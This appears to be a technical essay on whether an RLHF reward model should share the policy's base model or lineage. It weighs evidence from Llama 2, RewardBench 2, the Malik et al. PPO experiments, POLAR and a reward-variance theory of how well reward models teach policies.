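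Some evidence supports the argument. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models on data from larger models and found that they gave more wrong answers to questions they had not seen. But readers of Goldberg's post raised fair objections. One pointed out that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, the SFT models hallucinated less than the ones trained with PPO. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. Two readers also doubted that the argument holds when fine-tuning changes all the weights, since the model might then learn the missing fact.

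Even if Schulman was right, his argument is about demonstrations and doesn't require a reward model to share the policy's base. A demonstration shows the policy a correct answer but not that the policy would have missed it. Reinforcement learning also scores the policy's wrong guesses. According to The Decoder, Schulman's separate complaint about reward models was that they learn from rankings, which show that one answer is better but not by how much, or how badly the other one fails. He added that the people ranking the answers often lack the information to check a claim, so the model rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

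His argument does apply to one common use of reward models. In rejection sampling, the policy trains on the highest-scoring of N answers as if it were a demonstration. The first rounds of reinforcement learning for *Llama 2* used only this method. If the policy answers *Solo* 5% of the time and writes 20 answers, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reward model that has learned the right answer will pick out a lucky guess if there is one. The policy then trains on a confident answer to a question it couldn't reliably answer, and the 19 or so wrong guesses have no effect on training. Here, a reward model that knows more than the policy might well encourage hallucination, so Meta's worry about mismatched knowledge makes sense whichever model knows more.

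Meta's smaller chat models faced a larger mismatch anyway, because Meta ran rejection sampling only on its 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on that model's answers. This is close to the arrangement Schulman warned about, and Meta left its effects for later study.

### Knowing what the policy is unsure of

A better argument for a shared base is that the reward model might inherit the policy's signs of uncertainty. Many researchers think that a language model's hidden states contain some information about whether its answer is likely to be right. A reward model built from the policy's checkpoint might have similar hidden states. Even if it hadn't learned the title of the Han Solo film, it could learn that confident answers tend to be wrong when those states indicate uncertainty, and score them lower. An unrelated reward model would have different gaps in its knowledge,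 so its uncertainty would be a poorer guide to the policy's.

Nobody appears to have tested this idea with reward models, but a method for training policies relies on a similar one. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues teach a model to check its own factual answers. The model answers a question, then a related question that probes the same fact, then the original question again. It gives its answer if the first and last answers agree, and abstains otherwise. They teach this routine by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and exclude any step that contains a false answer from the training loss so that the model doesn't memorise that answer.

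Altinisik and colleagues train each model on examples built from its own answers so that the examples fit the model's own uncertainty. On a trivia test, one version of the method cut wrong answers by Google's Gemma 2 9B from 22.0% to 9.7% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. A simpler method, which trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong, led to fewer wrong answers (6.9%) but also far fewer correct ones (64.3%).

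The method doesn't use a reward model, so these results can't show that a reward model should share the policy's base. They do show that a model's own answers can reveal what it knows, while information about what is true can come from other sources. Altinisik and colleagues used reference answers and two larger judge models to assess truth, and a more capable model to write the probing questions. A PPO run can divide the work in the same way, using the policy's samples to show what it knows and an outside reward model to judge whether those samples are true.

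### How base models compare as scorers

If knowledge is what matters, a well-informed base model from another family should make as good a reward model as one from the policy's own family. Meta's figures for *Llama 2* can't settle this. On Meta's helpfulness test, its reward model picked the answer people preferred 63.2% of the time. GPT-4, with no training for the task, scored 58.6%, and a public reward model built on a small encoder scored 53.8%. Meta's model shared the policy's base model, but it had also been trained on preference data collected in the same way as the test data.

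RewardBench 2 offers a cleaner comparison, because Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the same data. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model scores four answers, one good and three bad, and gets a point if the good one comes first, so random scoring would earn 25%. The prompts fall into six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether the reward model can spot false statements.
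- Precise instruction following (160) uses requests such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Maths (183) runs from school geometry to college-level calculus.
- Safety (450) tests whether it prefers refusals where a request calls for one.
- Focus (495) tests whether it prefers answers that address the question.
- Ties (102) has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one.

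The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

The table shows the best reward model from each base after training on the 270,000 Tulu preference pairs combined with another 80,000 that the AI company Skywork selected from existing datasets.

| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Maths | Instructions | Safety | Ties | Focus | Average |
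|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.0 | 61.2 | 36.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 73.3 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 89.8 | 60.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 75.2 | 62.8 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.5 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 61.7 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 62.8 | 84.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 76.4 | 90.7 | 72.8 |
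| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 69.9 | 68.3 | 36.2 | 83.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 80.8 | 67.8 | 36.9 | 86.9 | 83.1 | 77.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 76.1 |

Following Meta's reasoning, a developer who wants a reward model for Tulu 3 8B SFT would train it from that same checkpoint. That reward model would score 68.2, while one trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which shares no weights with the policy, scores 73.3. The Tulu checkpoint produced the lower score even though it had an advantage, since Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning of training settings on it.

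The Qwen reward model leads the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by only half a point overall, but the two differ much more in individual categories. The Qwen model is about ten points better at maths, with 131 of 183 problems correct against 113, and it even beats both 70-billion-parameter reward models there. Qwen's chat models are also strong at maths, so this knowledge seems to carry over from the base. But the Qwen reward model is about ten points worse in safety and focus. The right base therefore depends on the task, and a maths project with a Llama policy might do well to choose a Qwen reward model.

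Factuality is the domain closest to Meta's worry, and the base model's family hardly affects scores there. The five reward models that start from post-trained checkpoints of 7 or 8 billion parameters score between 73.3 and 76.4. With 475 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so most of this spread could be chance. The two 70B models score about 81, perhaps because larger base models usually know more facts.

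Reward models trained from post-trained checkpoints scored higher on average than those trained from pretrained ones, by 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 5.1 for Qwen. Gaps in the pretrained models' factual knowledge explain little of this gain. For Llama, the factuality score rose by 2.3 points and maths by 0.5, while the Ties score rose by 22.3, which accounts for almost half of the average gain. Post-training did not always help, since the reward model trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT was worse at maths than the one trained from the pretrained model.

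Preference data had a stronger effect on factuality than the base model did. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.4 after training on the Tulu pairs alone and 62.5 after training on the Skywork pairs alone. The gap was similar for reward models built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 74.3 and 62.9. Both gaps are larger than the gain from increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Reward models with the same starting weights differed greatly in how well they used the knowledge in those weights, so a shared checkpoint can't guarantee that the scores will reflect that knowledge.

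The factuality scores also have limits. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which answers were accurate, and Malik and colleagues dropped the prompts on which the two disagreed. A false answer that both judged accurate could therefore count as true. Some of the false answers came from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Reward models caught these more easily than natural mistakes, so the benchmark probably makes hallucinations look easier to detect than they are. Because the answers come from many models, the benchmark tests general knowledge rather than how well a reward model catches one particular policy's errors. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, they found that a high score doesn't ensure a good run.

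### Larger and smaller scorers

If a reward model needs enough knowledge to judge responses, making it larger should help. In Meta's tests for *Llama 2*, larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones after training on a similar amount of data. But accuracy on comparisons is only a means to a better policy, and the policy can improve much less than the accuracy does.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained an SFT version of GLM4-9B, an open model from Zhipu AI, using reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters that had learned from the same data. With the 9B reward model and four sampled answers per prompt, PPO raised the policy's average on five tests, mostly of reasoning, from 50.7 to 52.3. The 32B reward model did better, but Hou and colleagues describe the benefit as modest. The larger model was more useful for best-of-N, where it only had to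 pick out a good answer. A better-informed reward model may therefore recognise good answers that PPO fails to teach the policy to write.

Hou and colleagues also held the reward model's size fixed and varied the policy's, up to about 200 billion parameters. Larger policies gained less, perhaps because a small reward model can't judge the answers of a policy that knows more than it does. But larger policies also start out better and have less room to improve, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A much smaller reward model can still work, since OpenAI trained its largest InstructGPT policy with one about a thirtieth of the policy's size.

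Recent small reward models are surprisingly strong. An 8-billion-parameter model that Skywork built from Llama 3.1 8B ranked first in the results that Malik and colleagues published with RewardBench 2. It scored 84.1, ahead of reward models and judges with 70 billion parameters or more. Skywork's 3B and 4B models from the same series scored 74.7 and 75.5, close to the 76.1 of the reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Size still helped within the series. On factuality, the 3B model scored 76.2, the 4B model 77.4, and the two 8B models 79.9 and 84.6.

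Large general-purpose models don't always judge factuality well, even though they know many more facts than small reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model when the ranking appeared, scored 75.5 on factuality, slightly below the 3B reward model. The way it judged answers may be part of the reason. General models either chose among the four answers or rated each from 1 to 10, and when rating they often gave several answers the same number, which earned only partial credit. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7 under the same rules.

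The effect of training is clearest in Skywork's models. An earlier reward model that the company built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.9 on factuality, and the later one from the same base scored 84.6. This gain of almost 15 points is about twice the difference between the 8B and 70B Llama reward models that Malik and colleagues trained.

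## Does a reward model from the policy's own lineage train a better policy?

In the most often cited experiment, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy against each of 17 reward models. The reward models from the policy's own line of checkpoints produced clearly better policies than three others that had scored higher on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues concluded that a reward model for RLHF should share the policy's lineage. But the 17 reward models were more alike than that advice suggests, and another project got large gains from reward models from a different family than the policy.

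### Seventeen reward models, one policy

The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Allen Institute trained it further with DPO and then with reinforcement learning, which produced two more Tulu checkpoints. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comes from the same pretrained model as these three but shares none of their post-training.

After PPO, Malik and colleagues tested the policies on nine tasks from the evaluation suite of *TÜLU 3* (2024), which covers skills such as factual recall, maths, coding and instruction following. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The Tulu checkpoint trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3, which is a fair measure of how well a model can perform after training on that data.

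| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu checkpoints, trained on data that included the Tulu pairs | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| From Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained only on the Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 57.0 and 58.5 | 49.2 and 50.0 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
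| From Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

The nine reward models in the first row raised the policy's average by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and their accuracy made almost no difference. The best policy overall averaged 60.7, and its reward model scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The policy trained with the least accurate of the nine still averaged 60.2. The three Llama-based reward models were the most accurate of the 17, but they raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

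Malik and colleagues trained the reward models in the last row on preference data with flipped labels to serve as low-scoring controls. One scored 21.9 on the benchmark, below the 25 expected from random scoring, and the policy trained with it finished at 54.2. The policy trained with the Llama-based reward model, which scored 72.9 on the benchmark, finished only slightly higher, at 54.5.

Some runs differ only in the reward model's starting checkpoint. After one pass over the combined Tulu and Skywork data at the same learning rate, a reward model started from Tulu 3 8B SFT produced a policy that scored 60.4, while two started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tulu data alone, two Tulu-based reward models produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, and a Llama-based one produced a policy that scored 56.4. Policies from reward models with identical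 settings differed by only 0.8 and 1.3 points, so the gaps of 3 to 6 points between checkpoints are unlikely to be due to chance.

The scores are also slightly inflated, because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy. Even at its best checkpoint, the policy trained with the most accurate reward model was barely better than it had been before PPO.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether the strength of the KL penalty caused the gap. Reward models can differ in the scale of their scores, and a fixed penalty restricts the policy more when the scores are close together. The researchers repeated the mismatched runs with a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. Lowering the coefficient that far has about the same effect as multiplying every score by 1.5, so this check would not have fully corrected for the difference if the Llama-based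 scores were closer together by a factor of two or more.

### Better at picking answers, worse at training

The best-of-16 results go the other way. When the reward models only had to pick the best of the policy's answers, the Llama-based ones scored 54.7 to 56.4, higher than all nine in the first row. (Best-of-16 used seven tasks rather than nine, so its scores can be compared with one another but not with the PPO scores.)

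The Llama-based reward models were better at identifying good answers, even though the answers came from the Tulu policy itself. This is strong evidence against the simplest argument for a shared lineage, that a reward model scores a close relative's answers more accurately. The problem in PPO was therefore not caused by inaccurate scoring of the policy's answers at the start of training.

But a reward model has to do more for PPO than for best-of-N. Best-of-N uses only the top-ranked answer, whereas PPO also uses the size of the differences between scores, so a reward model can rank answers well and still train the policy slowly if its scores are too close together. PPO also changes the policy, so the reward model then has to score answers unlike those it scored well at the start. A reward model with more exploitable weaknesses would do worse at that stage, although these results don't show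 whether the Llama-based ones had more.

Other benchmarks would have misled a developer in the same way. On the original RewardBench, the three Llama-based reward models scored 88.6 to 89.3, while the best of the nine for training scored 85.9. For PPO, Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the top-ranked reward model's training recipe in one's own setup rather than simply downloading the model. In their case, that means starting from a checkpoint of the policy's lineage. They consider the ranking a good guide for best-of-N.

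### How much the result says about lineage

All 17 reward models had the same tokenizer, architecture and pretrained ancestor as the policy. These shared traits cannot explain why some reward models trained the policy better than others, so the result does not show whether a reward model needs to share them. The PPO runs could have tested this by including the Qwen-based reward models, but they did not. The Allen Institute's training code stops with an error if the reward model's vocabulary differs in size from the policy's, according to its manual page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*.

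The result does show that the reward model needn't start from exactly the policy's checkpoint. Two of the nine reward models started from a later Tulu checkpoint, which had been trained further from the shared SFT checkpoint with DPO and then reinforcement learning. Their policies reached 59.8 and 59.9, so the further training evidently did no harm, even though it had changed the model considerably. In the safety tests of *TÜLU 3*, the SFT checkpoint resisted 88.3% of one well-known type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The checkpoint after reinforcement learning resisted 62.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct resisted 45.0%.

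The remaining difference is between Tulu's post-training and Meta's, and it has two possible explanations. A reward model may need the kind of post-training that the policy had, or it may need no particular post-training but Meta's makes it a worse reward model. A reward model built directly from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B would help to distinguish these explanations, since it has had neither kind of post-training. Malik and colleagues trained such reward models for the benchmark but didn't use them in PPO. The second explanation fits better with OpenAI's InstructGPT work, in which reward models gave similar results whether they started from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model. But those models are much older, and OpenAI did not compare them with a reward model built from a relative with different post-training.

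The number 17 also makes the experiment look larger than it was. There was only one policy, and all three mismatched reward models started from the same checkpoint, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If something about that checkpoint makes it a poor base for PPO reward models in general, all three would inherit the problem, and the result would have nothing to do with lineage.

A good test would be to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy instead, with reward models from both lineages. If lineage is what matters, the Llama-based reward models should now produce better policies. If those reward models are worse for training any policy, the Tulu-based ones should produce better policies again.

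The PPO settings may also have favoured the Tulu reward models. Malik and colleagues took the settings from the institute's 2024 PPO experiments, in which the policies and reward models were both Tulu models. A different learning rate might have suited the Llama-based reward models better, and trying a second KL coefficient only partly tests whether other settings would have helped them.

Mismatched chat templates could also explain why the Llama-based reward models worked well for selecting responses but poorly for training. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct mark the turns of a conversation differently, and the institute's PPO code passes the policy's tokens directly to the reward model. If the Llama-based reward models were trained on conversations in Meta's format, PPO would have given them an unfamiliar format, while best-of-16 could have used the right one. However, Malik and colleagues trained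 all their reward models with the same library, so they may well have used one format throughout.

### Skywork-only reward models

The second row of the table shows that starting a reward model from the policy's own checkpoint, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is not enough to match the first row. The second row's two reward models trained only on the Skywork pairs, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, on average about 2 points below the nine in the first row. Policies trained with the Llama-based reward models scored about 4.5 points below those nine, so changing the starting checkpoint lowered scores by roughly twice as much as changing the data.

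Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the prompts, since PPO used Tulu prompts and these reward models had trained on different ones. But the Skywork set is also less than a third the size of the Tulu set, and its answers and labels come from different sources. The Tulu data also had an advantage on these tests. The nine tasks come from the part of the evaluation suite that the Allen Institute consulted while developing Tulu 3, so the institute could choose data that helped on them.

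The best-of-16 scores support this explanation to some extent. The Skywork-only reward models scored 49.2 and 50.0, so they were worse at picking answers than eight of the nine, and that test involves no PPO. They may have learned less about the skills in question. However, the ninth scored lower still, at 48.0, and trained its policy to 60.2, so weaker judgement can't be the whole reason.

Adding the Tulu pairs to the Skywork pairs brought the policy's score back up to 60.4. A developer using an outside preference dataset with a related reward model may therefore benefit from mixing in data on the policy's own prompts.

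### The value model as another explanation

Changing the reward model can also change the value model. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 13B RM*, a value model in the institute's 2024 experiments started from the reward model's weights. If Malik and colleagues did the same, the reward and value models in the Llama-based runs were both Llama-based, and either could have limited the policy's performance.

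A bad value model can do real damage because PPO usually doesn't apply the final score to every token directly. It uses generalized advantage estimation, which blends the final score with the value model's forecasts. Suppose a token has $n$ tokens after it, the answer's final score is $R$, and $V_t$ is the forecast just before the token. Leaving out the KL penalty and any discount for later rewards, the token's advantage is

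$$A_t = \lambda^n R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}V_{t+k} - V_t.$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight PPO gives the real score relative to the value model's forecasts. At a common setting of 0.95, the real score has a weight of $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, for a token with 50 tokens to go. The other 92% goes to later forecasts. If the reward model gives a good answer 2.0 but the value model wrongly forecasts 0 throughout, that token's advantage is only about 0.15, compared with 2.0 when $\lambda$ is 1.

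Best-of-N sampling doesn't use a value model, so a poor value model would hurt PPO but leave the best-of-16 scores unchanged, which matches what Malik and colleagues observed.

However, the value model improves during training, and the evidence suggests that the effects of a poor start soon fade. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tried different starting points for the value model with a 7-billion-parameter policy. One run started it from the reward model, and another from the SFT model with a random output layer. The runs differed more early on but converged to similar results. The evidence is training curves for measures such as reward and answer length, not scores on independent tests, and neither run used a value model from a different lineage.

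*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) found that a standard value model started from a reward model takes 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. It proposes training a reward model to score unfinished answers consistently, so that the reward model can serve as a value model from the first step.

The early steps may still matter. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports, citing earlier research, that starting the value model from the reward model improves the first updates and reduces the policy's drift. A policy that learns from bad forecasts at the start might not fully recover. Training the value model alone before the policy starts to learn might prevent this, but the two projects that tried it got different results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that it made training more stable and recommends it. In *Reward Models Are Secretly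 Value Functions*, freezing the policy for the first 25 steps gave clearly worse results than letting it learn from the beginning.

The value model could explain part of the gap, but a few dozen bad steps seem too few to explain all of it. Running the same comparison with GRPO, which has no value model, would show how much of the gap the value model causes.

### Training other families' policies

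In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reward models to train policies from other model families. With their method, POLAR, they built reward models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters from pretrained InternLM2.5 models, and used each to train four policies with PPO. One policy, InternLM3 8B, belongs to a later generation of the same family. The other three were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

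A POLAR reward model doesn't judge an answer by itself. It receives a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and it scores how well the candidate matches the reference. Before it sees any human preferences, it learns to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big),$$

where one model wrote both $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another model wrote $b$. This stage needs no human labels, so Dou and colleagues could use a very large number of answers from many different models.

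They then fine-tuned the reward model on human rankings of three answers to the same prompt. The best answer served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best answer above the worst. During PPO, every prompt had a reference answer, and the policy received a higher reward for answers that resembled it in the ways people care about.

Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with five conventional reward models. The table shows how many points each reward model added to the policy's average on 20 benchmarks.

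| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy's average before PPO* | *56.5* | *47.4* | *55.0* | *64.5* |
| InternLM2, 7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork, from Gemma 2 27B | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM, 72B | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
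| POLAR, 1.8B | +6.1 | +5.4 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| POLAR, 7B | +6.7 | +9.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

The 7B POLAR model helped the unrelated policies about as much as the related one, and it helped Llama 3.1 8B the most. These results show that PPO can work when the reward model and policy come from different families and use different tokenizers.

Llama gained 9.0 points on average, but the gains were very uneven across categories. Its score rose from 15.6 to 37.0 on what Dou and colleagues call general tasks, and only from 70.7 to 72.1 on coding. Llama also started with the lowest average of the four, so it may have had the most to gain from any good reward model.

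### How much the reference answers contribute

POLAR was given a reference answer, which the conventional reward models lacked. A reference answer can contain the correct result of a calculation or a fact that the reward model hasn't learned, and checking a candidate against it is easier than judging the candidate alone.

Dou and colleagues measured this by removing parts of the method. The InternLM3 8B policy averaged 63.2 when trained with the full 7B POLAR model, and 60.8 when POLAR skipped the stage in which it learned to tell models apart. It averaged 59.7 when they also removed the reference answers, which left a conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings. The conventional reward model therefore accounted for about half of the 6.7-point gain, the references for about 1 point, and the extra training stage for 2.4.

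The versions without the extra stage did well on tests of human preference but trained worse policies. The two sizes of the full POLAR model scored about the same on those tests, but Llama 3.1 8B reached 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller one. As Malik and colleagues also found, accuracy on comparisons predicted the results of PPO poorly.

Learning from the reference answers alone does not fully explain the policies' improvement. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the policies directly on the same prompts and references, InternLM3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did not improve, and Qwen2.5 32B gained 1.3 points, compared with 6.0 when it was trained with the 7B POLAR model.

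Neither check fully covers policies unrelated to the reward model. The test without references used only InternLM3 8B, the policy closest to the reward model, so it doesn't show how much an unrelated policy depends on references. The fine-tuning test left out Llama 3.1 8B, the policy with the largest gain.

### Signs of a family advantage

Dou and colleagues didn't build a POLAR model from Llama or Qwen, so we can't tell from their results whether a matching base would have worked even better. The five conventional reward models allow a rough comparison, though, because some of them are related to some of the policies.

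The results give no sign that a Llama policy benefits from a Llama-based reward model. Skywork's reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B is similar in size to the InternLM2 reward model with 7 billion parameters. If family mattered a great deal, the Skywork model's lead over InternLM2 should be largest when the policy is Llama. It led by 1.2 points on Llama, but by 2.1 and 1.8 points on the two Qwen policies, which are related to neither reward model. Skywork's larger reward model, built from Google's Gemma 2, also did slightly better on Llama than its Llama-based one.

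The results look different for InternLM3 8B. The Llama-based reward model's lead shrank to 0.1 points there, as one would expect if the InternLM2 reward model had an advantage with its own family. The difference is clearest in coding, where the 7B InternLM2 reward model raised InternLM3's score by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 6.4 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.5.

A mismatch in family doesn't explain all of Llama's loss in coding, because its coding score also fell by 3.2 points with the reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B. The reward models also differ in their preference data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of family. The overall average can also mislead, since Llama's rose by 0.7 points with the InternLM2 reward model while its coding got much worse.

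## Why can one reward model teach one policy well and another badly?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy usually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) and tested it on policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, with reward models of up to 8 billion. If the theory is right, how well a reward model teaches depends partly on which policy it is teaching.

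### Reward variance

The theory's central quantity is reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a given policy is likely to produce. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ it is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Variance depends on the gaps between them, and gaps between answers that the policy never writes don't count.

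Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, listed from best to worst in true quality. Policy P writes *a* 10% of the time and *b* 90%. Policy Q writes *b* 10% of the time and *c* 90%.

| | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Variance for P | Variance for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.081 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.0002 |

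When a policy writes only two answers, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and their scores differ by $\Delta$, the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. For P and reward model 1, that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05², or about 0.0002.

Both reward models rank the three answers perfectly, so no accuracy test could distinguish them. But reward model 1 mainly separates bad answers from acceptable ones, which helps Q, while reward model 2 mainly separates acceptable answers from the best one, which helps P. The better reward model for a policy can also change during training. Once Q writes b almost every time, it is close to P's position and can learn little more from reward model 1.

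### Why low variance slows learning

The mechanism is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for every possible answer and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}$. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, change each number in proportion to its effect on the expected reward:

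$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

With reward model 1, P's average score is 0.955, so the push towards answer a is 0.1 × 0.045, or 0.0045. With reward model 2, the average is 0.145 and the push is 0.0855, which is 19 times as strong. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, P takes 19 times as long to reach any given probability of writing a with reward model 1 as with reward model 2.

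The same formula gives the squared length of the gradient as the sum of $\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$ over all answers. No probability exceeds 1, so this sum can't exceed the variance of the reward, which is the sum of $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2$. If the variance is low, the gradient is therefore small, however accurate the reward model is.

A KL penalty adds a second problem that more training can't solve. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the policy's odds of writing a over b by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, reward model 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises P's probability of writing a from 10% to only about 23%. Reward model 2 multiplies them by $e^{19}$, so P would write a almost every time.

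In a real language model the same weights affect every answer, so the mathematics is harder. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a chosen amount is at least a constant times

$$V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound covers both the reward model's own score and the true quality of the answers. Most of the work in the proof goes into ruling out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. The constant does depend on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and a large rise in that sensitivity during training could weaken the bound.

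*MMR1* (2025), a project on models that reason about images as well as text, proves a result in the other direction. With REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to that prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the reward model's score, which may not match true quality.

### Theorem 3

In Theorem 3, Razin and colleagues extend the argument to pairs of policies. They show that there are two reward models, $r$ and $r'$, and two groups of starting policies that differ in which reward model teaches them faster. For the first group, training with $r$ raises the true reward within a fixed time, while training with $r'$ can take arbitrarily long. For the second group, the reverse is true.

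The proof uses a prompt with two good answers, such as a mathematics question that can be solved by induction or by contradiction. Reward model $r$ gives the induction proof a score of 1 and everything else −1, while $r'$ gives the proof by contradiction a score of 1 and everything else −1. A policy that often writes induction proofs and almost never argues by contradiction learns quickly from $r$. With $r'$, nearly all of its answers score −1, so the variance of its rewards is close to zero and it hardly learns. Both groups of policies start with the same average true reward, so neither has an initial advantage.

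The theorem assumes tabular policies, exact gradients, infinitely small training steps and a weak KL penalty. Real policies meet none of the first three conditions. The theorem is also an existence result, so we can't use it to estimate how often real reward models differ in this way. Base models aren't part of the theorem, and a shared base matters in this theory only if it affects which answers the policy writes or how far apart the reward model scores them.

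### Which reward model was best for which policy

To see whether real models behave like this, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models. Four policies were Pythia and Llama 3.2 models after SFT, and two were Meta's own Instruct versions of Llama 3.2. In place of human judgement, they used scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the "true" reward. They trained the policies with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt, much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the rise in true reward, averaged over three runs.

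| Policy | GRM, from Gemma 2 2B | GRM, from Llama 3.2 3B | Tulu 2, from Llama 3 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

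The best reward model changes with the policy. The Tulu reward model was clearly best for Llama 3.2 1B but third for Pythia 2.8B and last for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Some differences are too small to count, including the one between the top two reward models for Pythia 1B and all those in the last row.

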